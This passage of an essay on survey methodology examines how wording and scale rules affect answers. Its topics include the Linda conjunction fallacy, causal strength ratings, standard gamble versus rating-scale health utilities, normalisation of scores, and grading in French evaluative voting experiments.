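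A later survey in the series avoided the confusion between a share and a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that participants gave the probability that more than 50% of panellists would agree, before 2100, that a defined kind of AI exists. The answer is clearly a probability, but it is the probability that the panel will agree, not that the AI will exist. A participant who expects the panel to be wrong should therefore give a different number from their own probability that the AI will exist.

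### What does "probability" mean to people who read it?

In the LEAP survey, some people apparently read a question about a share as one about a chance. The opposite may happen in a famous puzzle about a woman called Linda, where the question uses the word "probability" but many people may not take it in the mathematical sense.

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people to rank several statements about her by their probability. One described her as a bank teller, and another as both a bank teller and an active feminist. Between 80% and 90% ranked the statement with both descriptions above the one that mentioned only her job. This breaks the *conjunction rule*, which holds that two things can't be more probable together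 than either is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be the former.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people were answering a different question. Someone can apply the conjunction rule without reading Linda's description. But people normally expect a speaker to give them relevant information, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of the description, such as "plausible" or "fitting". On that reading, it is reasonable to rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller".

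To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. The students then explained the word "probability" as they would to someone who spoke little German. Hertwig and Gigerenzer classed only 7 of the 39 paraphrases as mathematical. Twelve of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

The classification is debatable. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", which counted as non-mathematical, but students who used the word may have meant how likely something is. The students had also already ranked the statements, so they may have chosen paraphrases that suited their rankings.

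A second experiment is better evidence, because it changed what "probability" was likely to mean without changing the word. Before judging probability, some students in Salzburg rated how typical Linda was of each group. Since they had just used her description to judge typicality, they had less reason to think that "probability" meant typicality too. Of these students, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who only judged probability. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the shares were 27% and 82%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the difference larger.

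### From "how probable" to "how many"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer also replaced probabilities with frequencies, asking how many women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists or both. This left little doubt about the meaning. When 20 other students paraphrased "frequency", 54 of their 55 answers referred to numbers or proportions, and none of the 20 broke the rule. Further groups answered different versions of the problem:

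| What students read | What they gave | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A description of Linda | Ranking by probability | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| 200 women like Linda, with Linda drawn at random from them | Estimates of probability | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| 200 women like Linda | Estimates of how many | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| A description of Linda, then 200 women like her | Estimates of how many | 5 of 25 (20%) |
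| A description of Linda, then an unstated number of women like her | Estimates of how many | 4 of 25 (16%) |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that frequencies help because a stated number of people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another. The table gives evidence against this explanation, since leaving out the number 200 made little difference. When the number was added to a question about probability, two-thirds of students still broke the rule. Part of the drop from 88% probably came from asking for estimates instead of a ranking, which reduced violations by about 30 percentage points in earlier studies.

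The most closely matched comparison in the table is between 67% and 13%, because both groups read about 200 women and gave estimates. Clearer meaning may not explain all of this large difference. The phrase "How many of these women" can prompt people to picture groups even when no number follows, so it may also make the rule easier to apply. A student could understand "probability" and still find it easier to count people than to compare two chances.

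### Errors that remain with clear wording

Kahneman and Hertwig tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Some judged "bank tellers" and others judged bank tellers who were also feminists, but nobody judged both. Hertwig suspected that "bank tellers and feminists" could be read as everyone who is either, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He therefore proposed "bank tellers and are feminists", which is awkward but can only mean people who are both.

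In one experiment, students also judged one unrelated group, high school teachers. In another they judged no other group, and in a third they ranked and judged five others. These were the average estimates:

| Unrelated groups | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

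Asking for frequencies was not enough to remove the error. When one or five unrelated groups were included, students gave significantly higher estimates for the smaller category than for bank tellers as a whole, regardless of how clear the phrase was. Only students who judged a single category with the clearer phrase gave consistent estimates. Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig had predicted this pattern.

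Kahneman thought that comparing groups led students to judge how well Linda fitted a stereotype, while a single item let them concentrate on the words. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra groups had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers, from 21.4 to 14.3, and hardly changed the estimate for the clearer phrase. Each experiment used different students, at two universities, so we can't tell from the figures whether Kahneman or Hertwig was right.

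The results are compatible with the much lower error rates in Salzburg, where each student judged bank tellers and feminist bank tellers side by side. A student who sees both groups can check that the smaller one has the smaller number. Students in the joint experiments could not make this check, so different students' estimates could be inconsistent even though no student had contradicted themselves.

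Asking people about bets is another way to avoid the word "probability". A person who wants to win money should never prefer a bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller to a bet on her being a bank teller, since the second bet wins whenever the first does. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about bets, the share of people who violated this rule fell from 89% to 56%. Some of the 56% may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, as 6 of 17 students in Munich said they had.

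Later experiments ruled out more of these readings. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, used bets and statements that clearly joined two claims, and found errors as often under betting instructions as under the usual probability instructions. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, designed their bets to discourage the "not a feminist" reading and still found frequent violations. The debate about the word "and" continued for years, and Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, replied to a newer version of Hertwig's argument.

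It seems likely that the word "probability" leads some people to judge how well a description fits, and that others understand the word but still make a mistake. The share of people who break the rule therefore overstates how many reason badly about chances, but some people still break it when the word is replaced.

### How strongly does a medicine cause headaches?

A question about causes can be ambiguous even if it doesn't mention probability. Suppose 60 out of 100 people get a headache on an ordinary day, and 80 out of 100 similar people get one after taking a medicine. A researcher asks, "To what extent does the medicine cause headaches, from 0 to 100?"

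Two people who both understand the figures correctly could give different answers. One could answer 20, because the medicine adds 20 headaches per 100 people. The other could answer 50, because 60 of the people who took it would have had a headache anyway, and it caused a headache in 20 of the remaining 40.

Now suppose the researcher asks, "Of 100 people who would not otherwise have a headache, how many would get one if they took the medicine?" The answer is 50. The new question specifies which people to consider, so 20 is no longer a possible answer.

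Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), in *From Covariation to Causation*, give formulas for both readings. The added risk, or *contingency*, is the probability of the effect when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent:

ΔP = P(e|c) − P(e|not c)

Here c is the cause and e is the effect. The probability that the cause produces the effect in a case that would not otherwise have it is the *causal power*, q:

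q = ΔP / (1 − P(e|not c))

For the medicine, ΔP is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and q is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The formula for q assumes that the medicine works independently of whatever else causes headaches. It would give the wrong answer if, for example, the medicine affected only people who were already prone to headaches.

For a treatment that prevents something, the divisor is the probability of the effect without the treatment, because a drug can only prevent headaches that people would otherwise have had. Buehner and colleagues compare two imaginary trials of headache drugs, each with eight people on the drug and eight on a placebo. In the first trial, eight people get headaches on the placebo and six on the drug. In the second, four get headaches on the placebo and two on the drug. Both drugs reduce the risk by 25 percentage points, but the first prevents a quarter of the headaches and the second prevents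 half.

In a third trial, nobody in either group has a headache. The difference in risk is zero, but the trial provides no information about whether the drug works. Someone who interprets a question about strength as a question about this difference can answer 0, while someone who interprets it as a question about causal power has no basis for any number.

### Which reading do people choose?

Buehner and colleagues used a plain-language question in their first experiment. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked at records of rats that had or had not received a vaccine, and rated how strongly the vaccine prevented a disease, from 0 (does not prevent the disease at all) to 100 ("prevents the disease every time"). The students could not answer "I don't know", though some sets of records, like the third headache trial, gave them no way to tell how strong the effect was.

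One reviewer worried that these endpoint labels would make people think of causes as all-or-nothing. Buehner and colleagues replied that "not at all" is equivalent to a probability of 0% and "every time" to 100%, with intermediate probabilities in between. That is true, but it doesn't specify which probability students should rate. If four of eight unvaccinated rats fall ill and two of eight vaccinated ones do, a student could answer 25 for the percentage-point reduction in risk or 50 for the share of cases prevented. A student who took "every time" to mean every vaccinated rat might answer 75, because six of the eight stayed healthy.

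Most earlier studies that used standard questions about causal strength did not find that people's answers followed causal power. When Buehner and colleagues instead asked a hypothetical question about how many cases would show the effect, the answers did follow it. So at least some of the earlier failures may have been due to the question rather than to how people reason about causes.

Researchers at University College London pointed out that the new wording changed two things. People had to imagine what would happen to cases without the effect, and they had to answer with a frequency, which in other tasks makes people pay more attention to how common something is to begin with. The researchers designed an experiment to separate the two influences. Whichever matters more, the new question also gave people a definite group to count, unlike the scale from "not at all" to "every time".

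The two readings give the same number when the effect never occurs without the cause. If nobody gets a headache on an ordinary day and 20 out of 100 people get one after taking the medicine, the added risk and the causal power are both 20%. A researcher who compares the two wordings only in cases like this could find identical answers and wrongly conclude that the questions are equivalent.

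## What happens when a score for value is defined as a probability?

A score for how good something is can also be defined as a probability. Health economists have compared such scores with plain-language ones since the 1970s, because they need a number for how good life is with a particular illness. They multiply this number by years of life to get *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Ten years in a state of health scored at 0.7 count as seven QALYs. Health services use these totals to decide which treatments are worth their cost.

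The simplest method is a rating line, also called a visual analogue scale. People mark how good a state of health is on a line from 0 to 100, where 100 is full health and 0 is death or the worst health they can imagine. A mark at 70 gives the state a value of 0.70.

In a *standard gamble*, people choose between living in a particular health state for certain and having a treatment with a chance p of restoring full health and a chance 1 − p of causing immediate death. The interviewer changes p until the person finds the two options equally attractive. If this happens when the chance of full health is 90%, the state gets a value of 0.90.

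### Why the chance equals the value

The reasoning comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. *Utility* (U) is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. According to the theory, a consistent person values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. Someone who finds the two options equally attractive must therefore give them the same utility:

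U(state) = p × U(full health) + (1 − p) × U(death)

The zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Economists can therefore set the utility of death at 0 and that of full health at 1:

U(state) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Defining a score as a probability gives it a definite meaning. A person who values a state at 0.90 would accept the treatment if it had a 91% chance of success but refuse it at 89%. A mark at 90 on a rating line doesn't imply any such choice. The method also works outside medicine. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* applies the same equation to levels of life satisfaction.

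### The same people, two scores

In *Dermatology patient-derived health utility of facial angiofibroma associated with tuberous sclerosis complex*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with 100 patients from skin clinics in Sydney. The patients looked at pictures of blindness and of facial angiofibroma, which causes small red bumps on the face. None of them had facial angiofibroma. They imagined living with each condition and rated it on a line from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health).

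They then did two tasks in which they imagined having 57 years left to live. One was a *time trade-off*, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be cured. This involves a sacrifice but no risk. The other was a standard gamble. These were the average scores:

| State of health | Rating line | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness in one eye | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
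| Blindness in both eyes | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Almost-clear angiofibroma | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Moderate angiofibroma | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The choice of method could easily affect whether a health service pays for a treatment. Suppose a cream improves angiofibroma from moderate to almost clear for 57 years. Lu and colleagues put the benefit at about 2.2 QALYs using the gamble scores, while the same calculation with the ratings gives about 11.5.

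Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. But other studies have found a gap in the same direction. *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2010) combined data from 1,318 people across 16 studies, in which each person valued the same states with both methods. The ratings were lower on average, by 0.23 of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores.

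In *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997) had 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam value different degrees of back pain and rheumatism. The worst state involved frequent moderate to severe pain and left people unable to do some of their work. Its average score was about 0.41 on the rating line and 0.67 in the gamble.

Ratings and gamble scores are comparable only if their endpoints are the same. In their study of reconstruction, *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on*, Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 40 patients to rate possible results of breast surgery. Without being told to, all the patients put their favourite result at 100 and their least favourite at 0. The median rating for a poor reconstruction was 27.5. When the interviewer added death to the rating scale,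 that median rose to 95, slightly higher than the median gamble score of 0.93 (equivalent to 93 out of 100).

### Converting ratings into gamble scores

Ratings are quicker to collect than gamble scores, so a fixed rule for converting one into the other would save researchers a lot of work. The best-known proposal goes back to Torrance (1976), in *Social preferences for health states*:

U = 1 − (1 − V)^a

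Here V is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, U is the gamble score and a is an exponent that researchers estimate from data. The difference 1 − V is how far the state falls short of full health, and an exponent above 1 makes this shortfall smaller. With Torrance's exponent of 1.6, a rating of 0.50 gives a gamble score of 0.67, because the shortfall of 0.50 becomes 0.50^1.6, or 0.33. Ratings of 0 and 1 stay the same.

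Later studies produced different exponents. *Do visual analogue scale (VAS) derived standard gamble (SG) utilities agree with...* (Rashidi, Anis and Marra, 2006) lists values of 1.6, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.7 and 2.9. With the highest of these, a rating of 0.50 becomes 0.87. The paper also lists two formulas in a different form, U = V^0.56 and U = V^0.47, which turn 0.50 into 0.68 and 0.72.

Gamble scores can even be lower than ratings. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports exponents of 1.229 and 0.841 for two groups in one study. The second exponent converts a rating of 0.50 into a gamble score of 0.44.

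Some researchers nevertheless borrow an exponent from earlier work. *Cost effectiveness of outpatient treatment for febrile neutropaenia in adult cancer patients*, for example, used 1.61 to convert the ratings of 77 patients. In *Visual analog scales*, Torrance and two colleagues later recommended giving ratings only a limited role, and wanted researchers to estimate a new curve for each study. McCabe and Stevens (2004) objected in *Visual Analogue Scales* that even this may not be enough, because other kinds of curve, and sometimes a straight line, can fit the data better.

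### Dislike of risk

People may score a state higher in the gamble because they don't want to risk losing what they have. Parkin and Devlin (2004), in *Is there a case for using Visual Analogue Scale valuations in Cost-Utility* Analysis, give the example of someone who has some trouble walking and rates this state at 0.90. A treatment offers a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of a much worse state, which the person rates at 0.02. The average value of the treatment is:

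0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902

This is slightly above 0.90, but many people would refuse the treatment. Refusing would not contradict their ratings, which measure how much better one state is than another, not how much risk they would take to reach it. The economists James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin called this extra caution *relative risk attitude*. On their account, a gamble score combines the strength of a preference, which a rating measures, with an attitude to risk. The exponent in Torrance's formula could then measure caution.

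Time trade-offs involve no risk, so if dislike of risk were the whole explanation, they should produce scores close to the ratings. In Sydney, time trade-off scores were much closer to the gamble scores. *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) also reports an average difference of only 0.01 across eight comparisons of time trade-offs with other direct methods, six of them with standard gambles. But when Doctor and colleagues combined 19 studies, time trade-offs and ratings gave about the same scores.

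Time trade-offs have biases of their own, which may partly cancel out. Some people are reluctant to give up any years of life, which raises the score. Others care less about distant years than near ones, so they give up the distant years easily, which lowers the score. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to risk.

### Certainty and losses

People also tend to give certainty extra weight. On a curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices, a 90% chance of a good outcome counts for only about 71% as much as having it for certain. Someone who values a state of health at 0.71 would then refuse the gamble until the chance of full health reached 90%, and the researcher would record a value of 0.90 instead of 0.71.

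*Loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, has a similar effect. Suppose a person values a state at 0.60 and thinks of it as what they already have. Full health would be a gain of 0.40, and death would be a loss of 0.60. If losses count twice as much as gains, the two sides balance when:

p × 0.40 = 2 × (1 − p) × 0.60

The solution is p = 0.75, so the gamble score is 0.75 instead of 0.60.

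Doctor and colleagues used these ideas to correct the gamble scores in their 16 studies. Allowing for the extra weight on certainty reduced the gap from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.09. Also allowing for losses and the way the gamble presents them reduced it to 0.01. This is fairly strong evidence, because the size of the correction came from research on gambles and was not chosen to match the ratings. For the students' worst state, the correction lowers the gamble score from 0.67 to 0.40, almost the same as the rating of 0.41.

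The correction works less well for some of the conditions in Sydney. It gives blindness in both eyes a score of 0.54, well above its rating of 0.42, and almost-clear angiofibroma a score of 0.73, well below its rating of 0.88. For moderate angiofibroma, the corrected score of 0.67 is close to the rating of 0.68.

Doctor and colleagues applied the correction to averages, which can also introduce error. Suppose half of a group gives a state 0.80 and the other half gives it 1.00. Correcting their average of 0.90 produces 0.65. Correcting each person's score first produces 0.51 and 1.00, which average 0.76. The size of the error depends on how much people's scores differ, and a larger sample doesn't change that. Doctor and colleagues expected little error because most of the averages were precise, but precise averages don't rule it out. Correcting individual answers might therefore have left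 part of the gap.

### Ratings that depend on the list

Ratings have a different weakness, which is that people tend to spread their marks along the line whatever they are rating. Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested this by giving their students two lists of six health states. Four states, including one with frequent light to moderate pain, were on both lists, and the other two differed. The pain state was better than two of the other states on one list and better than three on the other.

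The state's average rating was 0.62 on the first list and 0.71 on the second. Its gamble scores were 0.87 and 0.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students apparently judged the pain the same way both times but marked it at a different place on the line. The three other states that appeared on both lists kept the same ranks, and their ratings hardly changed.

This helps explain why researchers can't agree on an exponent. When the gamble offered 30 years of life, the best-fitting exponent for this state was 2.34 for students with the first list and 1.59 for those with the second. The formula had to convert different ratings into nearly the same gamble score, so the exponent was different for each group.

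Rating one item at a time doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people can supply their own comparisons. Doctor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Birnbaum asked one group how large the number 9 was and another group how large 221 was. The average rating was higher for 9, presumably because people compared it with other one-digit numbers and compared 221 with other three-digit numbers.

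Spreading can raise or lower a rating, so it doesn't by itself explain why ratings are usually lower than gamble scores. It could explain this if researchers mostly listed mild conditions, because people would then use the lower part of the line for states that are not very bad.

### Is either score the true value?

Supporters of the gamble argue that medical decisions usually involve risk, so the values that guide them should include people's attitudes to risk. They also point out that the gamble follows from a theory of rational choice. The experiment with two lists also supports the gamble, since its scores stayed almost the same. Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee (2001), in *Visual Analog Scales, Standard Gambles, and Relative Risk Aversion*, likewise found that the other states in the task affected gambles much less than ratings.

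But the gamble gives the right value only if people behave as expected utility theory requires, and there is plenty of evidence that they don't. Parkin and Devlin add that the theory is about individuals, while QALYs guide decisions for whole populations. A patient deciding whether to have an operation has good reason to consider her fear of a bad result. A health service that treats thousands of patients can predict the overall results fairly well, so it is less clear that the scores it uses should include this fear.

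Gamble scores are also hard to compare between people. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* points out that someone may accept only a small risk of death because they think the illness is mild or because they are terrified of dying. A person with an extreme fear of death could score almost every illness near 1, even illnesses they consider very different.

In *Feasibility, comparability, and reliability of the standard gamble compared with the rating scale* (2017), 500 Koreans valued nine health states and found the rating line the quickest and easiest method. Their ratings were also the most consistent when they repeated the task, with a reliability of 0.906 compared with 0.841 for the gamble, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, people who see the same list twice may spread their answers in the same way both times, so consistency doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

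McCabe and Stevens argue that researchers should stop using the line to measure preferences for health, because the drawback of having to correct the ratings outweighs the benefit of its simplicity. Other researchers are more optimistic about those corrections. After Alan Schwartz adjusted the students' ratings for the effect of the list, the ratings were consistent with a single underlying value for each state.

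Neither method is a good standard for judging the other. Gamble scores are more useful for finding out what risks people would accept, but they aren't pure measures of how bad an illness is. Ratings avoid the question of risk, but differences between ratings from different lists may reflect the lists rather than the illnesses.

### Explaining a probability or just mentioning it

The same distinction applies to scores for restaurants. Suppose a diner gives a decent, dependable restaurant 65 out of 100 under plain-language wording. A researcher could define the score as a probability by offering her either a meal there or a gamble that would send her to the best or the worst restaurant in town. She might refuse the gamble until the chance of the best restaurant reached 90%. Her score would then rise from 65 to 90 without any change in her opinion of the food.

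Another diner with the same opinion might enjoy taking chances and accept the gamble at 60%. The new wording therefore changes how people turn opinions into numbers and also makes their scores depend on their attitudes to risk. This could change which restaurant has the highest average score.

Suppose the researcher keeps the original question and only adds, "You may read your score as a probability." The diner can't tell from this what outcome the probability refers to or what she would get if she lost. She may ignore the sentence and answer 65 again, or she may make up a meaning, such as the chance that she would enjoy her next meal there, which involves no gamble between the best and worst restaurants.

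The health studies can't show how people would respond to such a sentence, because their participants had to choose between a certain outcome and a specific gamble. Even if the sentence didn't change the scores, the researcher couldn't conclude that ratings and gambles measure the same thing.

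## Must the best item get the maximum score?

A diner who rates four restaurants from 0 to 100 has to decide what 100 means. If it means the best restaurant she can imagine, her favourite of the four might get 80. If it means the best of the four, her favourite gets 100, even if its food is ordinary. In the second case she is following the *top-item rule*, under which the best item in a list must get the maximum score.

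"Rate these restaurants from 0 to 100" leaves it unclear whether the best restaurant on the list must get 100, and an endpoint label such as "100 = best" doesn't help. Some people give their top item the maximum without being told to. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the breast cancer patients all put their favourite result of surgery at 100.

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, describe the same choice for voters who grade every candidate in an election. A voter can stretch her opinions to fit the ballot, so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1:

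v = 1 − (u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min)

Here v is the grade a voter gives a candidate, u is how highly she values that candidate, and u_max and u_min are the values she puts on the best and worst candidates. But a voter who thinks all the candidates are bad may not want to give anyone the top grade. Baujard and colleagues suggest that she may imagine two more candidates, one absolutely good and one absolutely bad, and grade the real ones against those. If her favourite is halfway between the imaginary two, he gets 0.5 instead of 1. Both grades sincerely express the same opinion of him.

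### Four meanings and their rules

Telling people that a score is a probability doesn't settle the matter, because different probabilities follow different rules. Some scores between 0 and 100 that look like probabilities aren't probabilities at all. Suppose the diner will eat at exactly one of the four restaurants tonight. A researcher could ask her four questions about each of them:

| Question | Rule for the four scores |
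|---|---|
| What is the chance that you will eat here tonight? | They must add up to 100 |
| What is the chance that you would enjoy a meal here? | None |
| How possible is it that you will eat here tonight? | At least one must be 100 |
| How far does this count as a cheap restaurant? | None |

The chances that she will eat at each restaurant add up to 100 because she will eat at exactly one of them. Giving her favourite 100 would usually be a mistake here, since that leaves 0 for the other three. Juster worried that households might ignore this limit when it came to appliances. But enjoying a meal at one restaurant doesn't prevent her from enjoying one at another, so she can give all four a 90, or all four a 10.

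The question about possibility comes from possibility theory, a mathematical alternative to probability in which a degree of 1 means that an outcome would be completely unsurprising. If one of the outcomes has to happen, at least one must have a degree of 1, so the top-item rule holds. Several outcomes can have a degree of 1 at once, so a diner with no idea where she will eat could give all four restaurants 100 for possibility, but only 25 each for probability.

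In fuzzy set theory, a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 expresses how far something belongs to a vague category such as "cheap". Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, use these degrees for the situations that a decision-maker thinks might arise. They point out that a person can change one degree without changing the others, which is impossible with probabilities because they must sum to 1. They don't require any degree to reach 1, only that at least one is above 0, and they chose 1 as the upper limit to keep the notation simple.

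"How good is this restaurant?" seems closest to the question about cheapness, so a diner has no logical reason to give her favourite 100. If a researcher also tells her that she may read her score as a probability, she has to guess which rule applies.

### Rescaling 80, 60, 40 and 20

Researchers can also apply a rule after people have answered, by rescaling each person's scores. This is *normalisation*. Suppose the diner gives restaurants A, B, C and D scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20:

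| Rule | Calculation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original scores | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Maximum of 100 | Multiply by 100/80 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Sum of 100 | Multiply by 100/200 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Range of 0 to 100 | Subtract 20, then multiply by 100/60 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 0 |

All three calculations preserve the order of the restaurants and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores, which are equal within each row. Only the first two preserve ratios. A's score is still twice C's after either of them, but it is three times C's after rescaling by range. The number of restaurants at or above a fixed threshold can also change. One restaurant originally scores 70 or more, but two do after rescaling to a maximum of 100, and none do after rescaling to a sum of 100.

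All three calculations remove the overall level of the scores. Another diner, who gives the same restaurants 40, 30, 20 and 10, gets the same numbers as the first, although she may think much less of the food. Rescaling by range removes even more. Someone who gives 90, 80, 70 and 60 also gets 100, 67, 33 and 0, so a restaurant she considered decent now looks worthless.

Normalisation can therefore change which item has the highest average. Suppose one diner gives A 80 and B 60, while another, who dislikes both, gives A 20 and B 30. A has the higher average, 50 to 45. After each diner's scores are rescaled to a maximum of 100, A gets 100 and 67, B gets 75 and 100, and B leads by 87.5 to 83.3. Rescaling enlarges the second diner's small preference for B because it gives her favourite the same score as the first diner's favourite, even though she likes hers much less.

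Adding an item to the list can also lower a normalised score. If a fifth restaurant opens and the first diner gives it 100, rescaling to a maximum of 100 leaves A at 80, 20 points lower than before, even though her opinion of A hasn't changed.

### Giving the most important item 100

Most experiments on these rules concern importance rather than quality. To help someone choose a phone, for instance, an analyst may ask how important price, battery life and camera quality are to them. The analyst multiplies each importance rating, or weight, by how well a phone does on that attribute, and adds up the results. Doubling every weight doubles every phone's total, so the same phone still comes first and only the relative sizes of the weights matter. The top-item rule therefore does no harm here, but with restaurant ratings it would hide whether any of the restaurants is good.

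*A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001) tested three sets of instructions. With *direct rating*, people scored each attribute in turn from 0 to 100. With *Max100*, they first gave 100 to the most important attribute, or to several if they tied, and then rated the others relative to it. With *Min10*, they first gave 10 to the least important attribute and then rated the others relative to that.

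People gave their weights twice, so Bottomley and Doyle could check how consistent the weights were. Max100 was somewhat more reliable than direct rating, and both were considerably more reliable than Min10. To see whether this would affect decisions, Bottomley and Doyle applied each person's two sets of weights to simulated options. The two sets led to the same choice 91% of the time with Max100, 87% with direct rating and 75% with Min10. People also preferred Max100 and direct rating to Min10.

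If someone gives their top attribute 90 one day and 100 the next, and changes all their other scores in proportion, the same option still wins. Such rescaling therefore can't explain the gap between 91% and 87%. Max100 seems to have made the relative weights slightly steadier, perhaps because everyone had a clear point of comparison.

Min10 also provides a point of comparison, so having one can't be enough. Its results may be poor because it sets no upper limit. Someone might give the most important attribute 50 on one occasion and 100 on another, which makes it first five times and then ten times as important as the least important one. People may also find it hard to judge every attribute against one they hardly care about.

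These results are a good reason to prefer Max100 to Min10, but only a weak reason to prefer it to direct rating, because consistent weights aren't necessarily accurate.

The three methods produced different patterns of weights from the most important attribute to the least. A researcher therefore can't assume that direct ratings rescaled to a maximum of 100 match the answers people would have given under Max100.

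### Dividing 100 points

Researchers have shown more clearly that rescaling people's scores to total 100 afterwards is different from asking people for scores that total 100. In *point allocation*, people divide a fixed total, usually 100 points, among the items. Doyle, Green and Bottomley (1997) state their conclusion in their title, "Judging Relative Importance: Direct Rating and Point Allocation Are Not Equivalent".

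Doyle (1999), in *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments*, reports that when items are ordered from most to least important, direct ratings fall in a nearly straight line, while allocated points fall steeply at first and then level off. In a hypothetical example, someone whose direct ratings are 80, 60, 40 and 20 might divide 100 points into 50, 27, 14 and 9. Rescaling the direct ratings to total 100 gives 40, 30, 20 and 10, which doesn't reproduce the steep early drop.

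Doyle argues that a fixed total makes people think of the task as sharing out a limited amount. The same curve appears in problems that are about sharing, such as dividing a budget, which supports his explanation because it suggests that the curve isn't a quirk of one answer format. People who believe that their probabilities must add up to 100 might also produce this curve, although judging chances is a different task from dividing a budget.

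Point allocation was also less consistent than direct rating. In Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, people's two sets of weights led to the same simulated option 88% of the time with direct rating and 74% with point allocation. People also preferred direct rating. With a fixed total, changing one score means changing at least one other.

Judgements of importance have no correct answer to check either method against. *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2013) therefore used perceptual tasks, which have objectively verifiable answers.

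### Different weights, similar totals

Differences between methods may matter little once researchers average many people's answers. In *Does technique matter* (2014), van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues asked 60 Dutch and Canadian students to weight 14 criteria, such as disease severity and cost-effectiveness, for deciding which health treatments to fund. Every student rated the criteria from 1 to 5 and also used one other technique, assigned at random, with 15 students per technique.

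One group ranked the criteria and divided 100 points among them. Van Til and colleagues thought 14 criteria were too many for this, so they arranged them under broader headings. Other groups compared criteria in pairs, or picked the most and least important from sets of four. The last group used the 1 to 5 scale again, but with the criteria under headings.

van Til and colleagues then combined the weights with performance scores from an earlier study to estimate a treatment's overall value. The average estimate was between 45% and 47% of the maximum with every technique. Individual students were much less consistent. In the group that divided points, the correlation between a student's two sets of weights averaged 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the group's two sets of average weights was 0.83.

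van Til and colleagues concluded that the choice of technique has a negligible effect on group results but matters for individuals. The figures support the second half of this less well than they seem to. Students who used the 1 to 5 scale both times had an average correlation of only 0.53, hardly better than those who switched to dividing points. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from ordinary inconsistency, or from the headings, rather than from the fixed total.

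The stable group estimates are also less reassuring than they look, because the average weights were all fairly close to one another, between about 0.04 and 0.12, and moderate changes in such similar weights have little effect on the total. Van Til and colleagues had also normalised each student's weights before comparing the totals, which would have removed any difference caused by one technique leading students to give higher scores overall. The study can't show whether raw scores would stay the same when some people follow the top-item rule and others don't.

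### Voters who give nobody the top grade

Experiments during French presidential elections give a better idea of how many people follow the rule when nobody tells them to. Just after people voted, researchers invited them to grade every candidate on an unofficial ballot.

| Election | Top grade | Gave it to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | "Excellent" (six grades in words) | 48% |
| 2012 | 20 (scale from 0) | At least 71% |
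| 2017 | 3 (scale from 0) | 16% |
| 2017 | 5 (scale from 0) | 35% |

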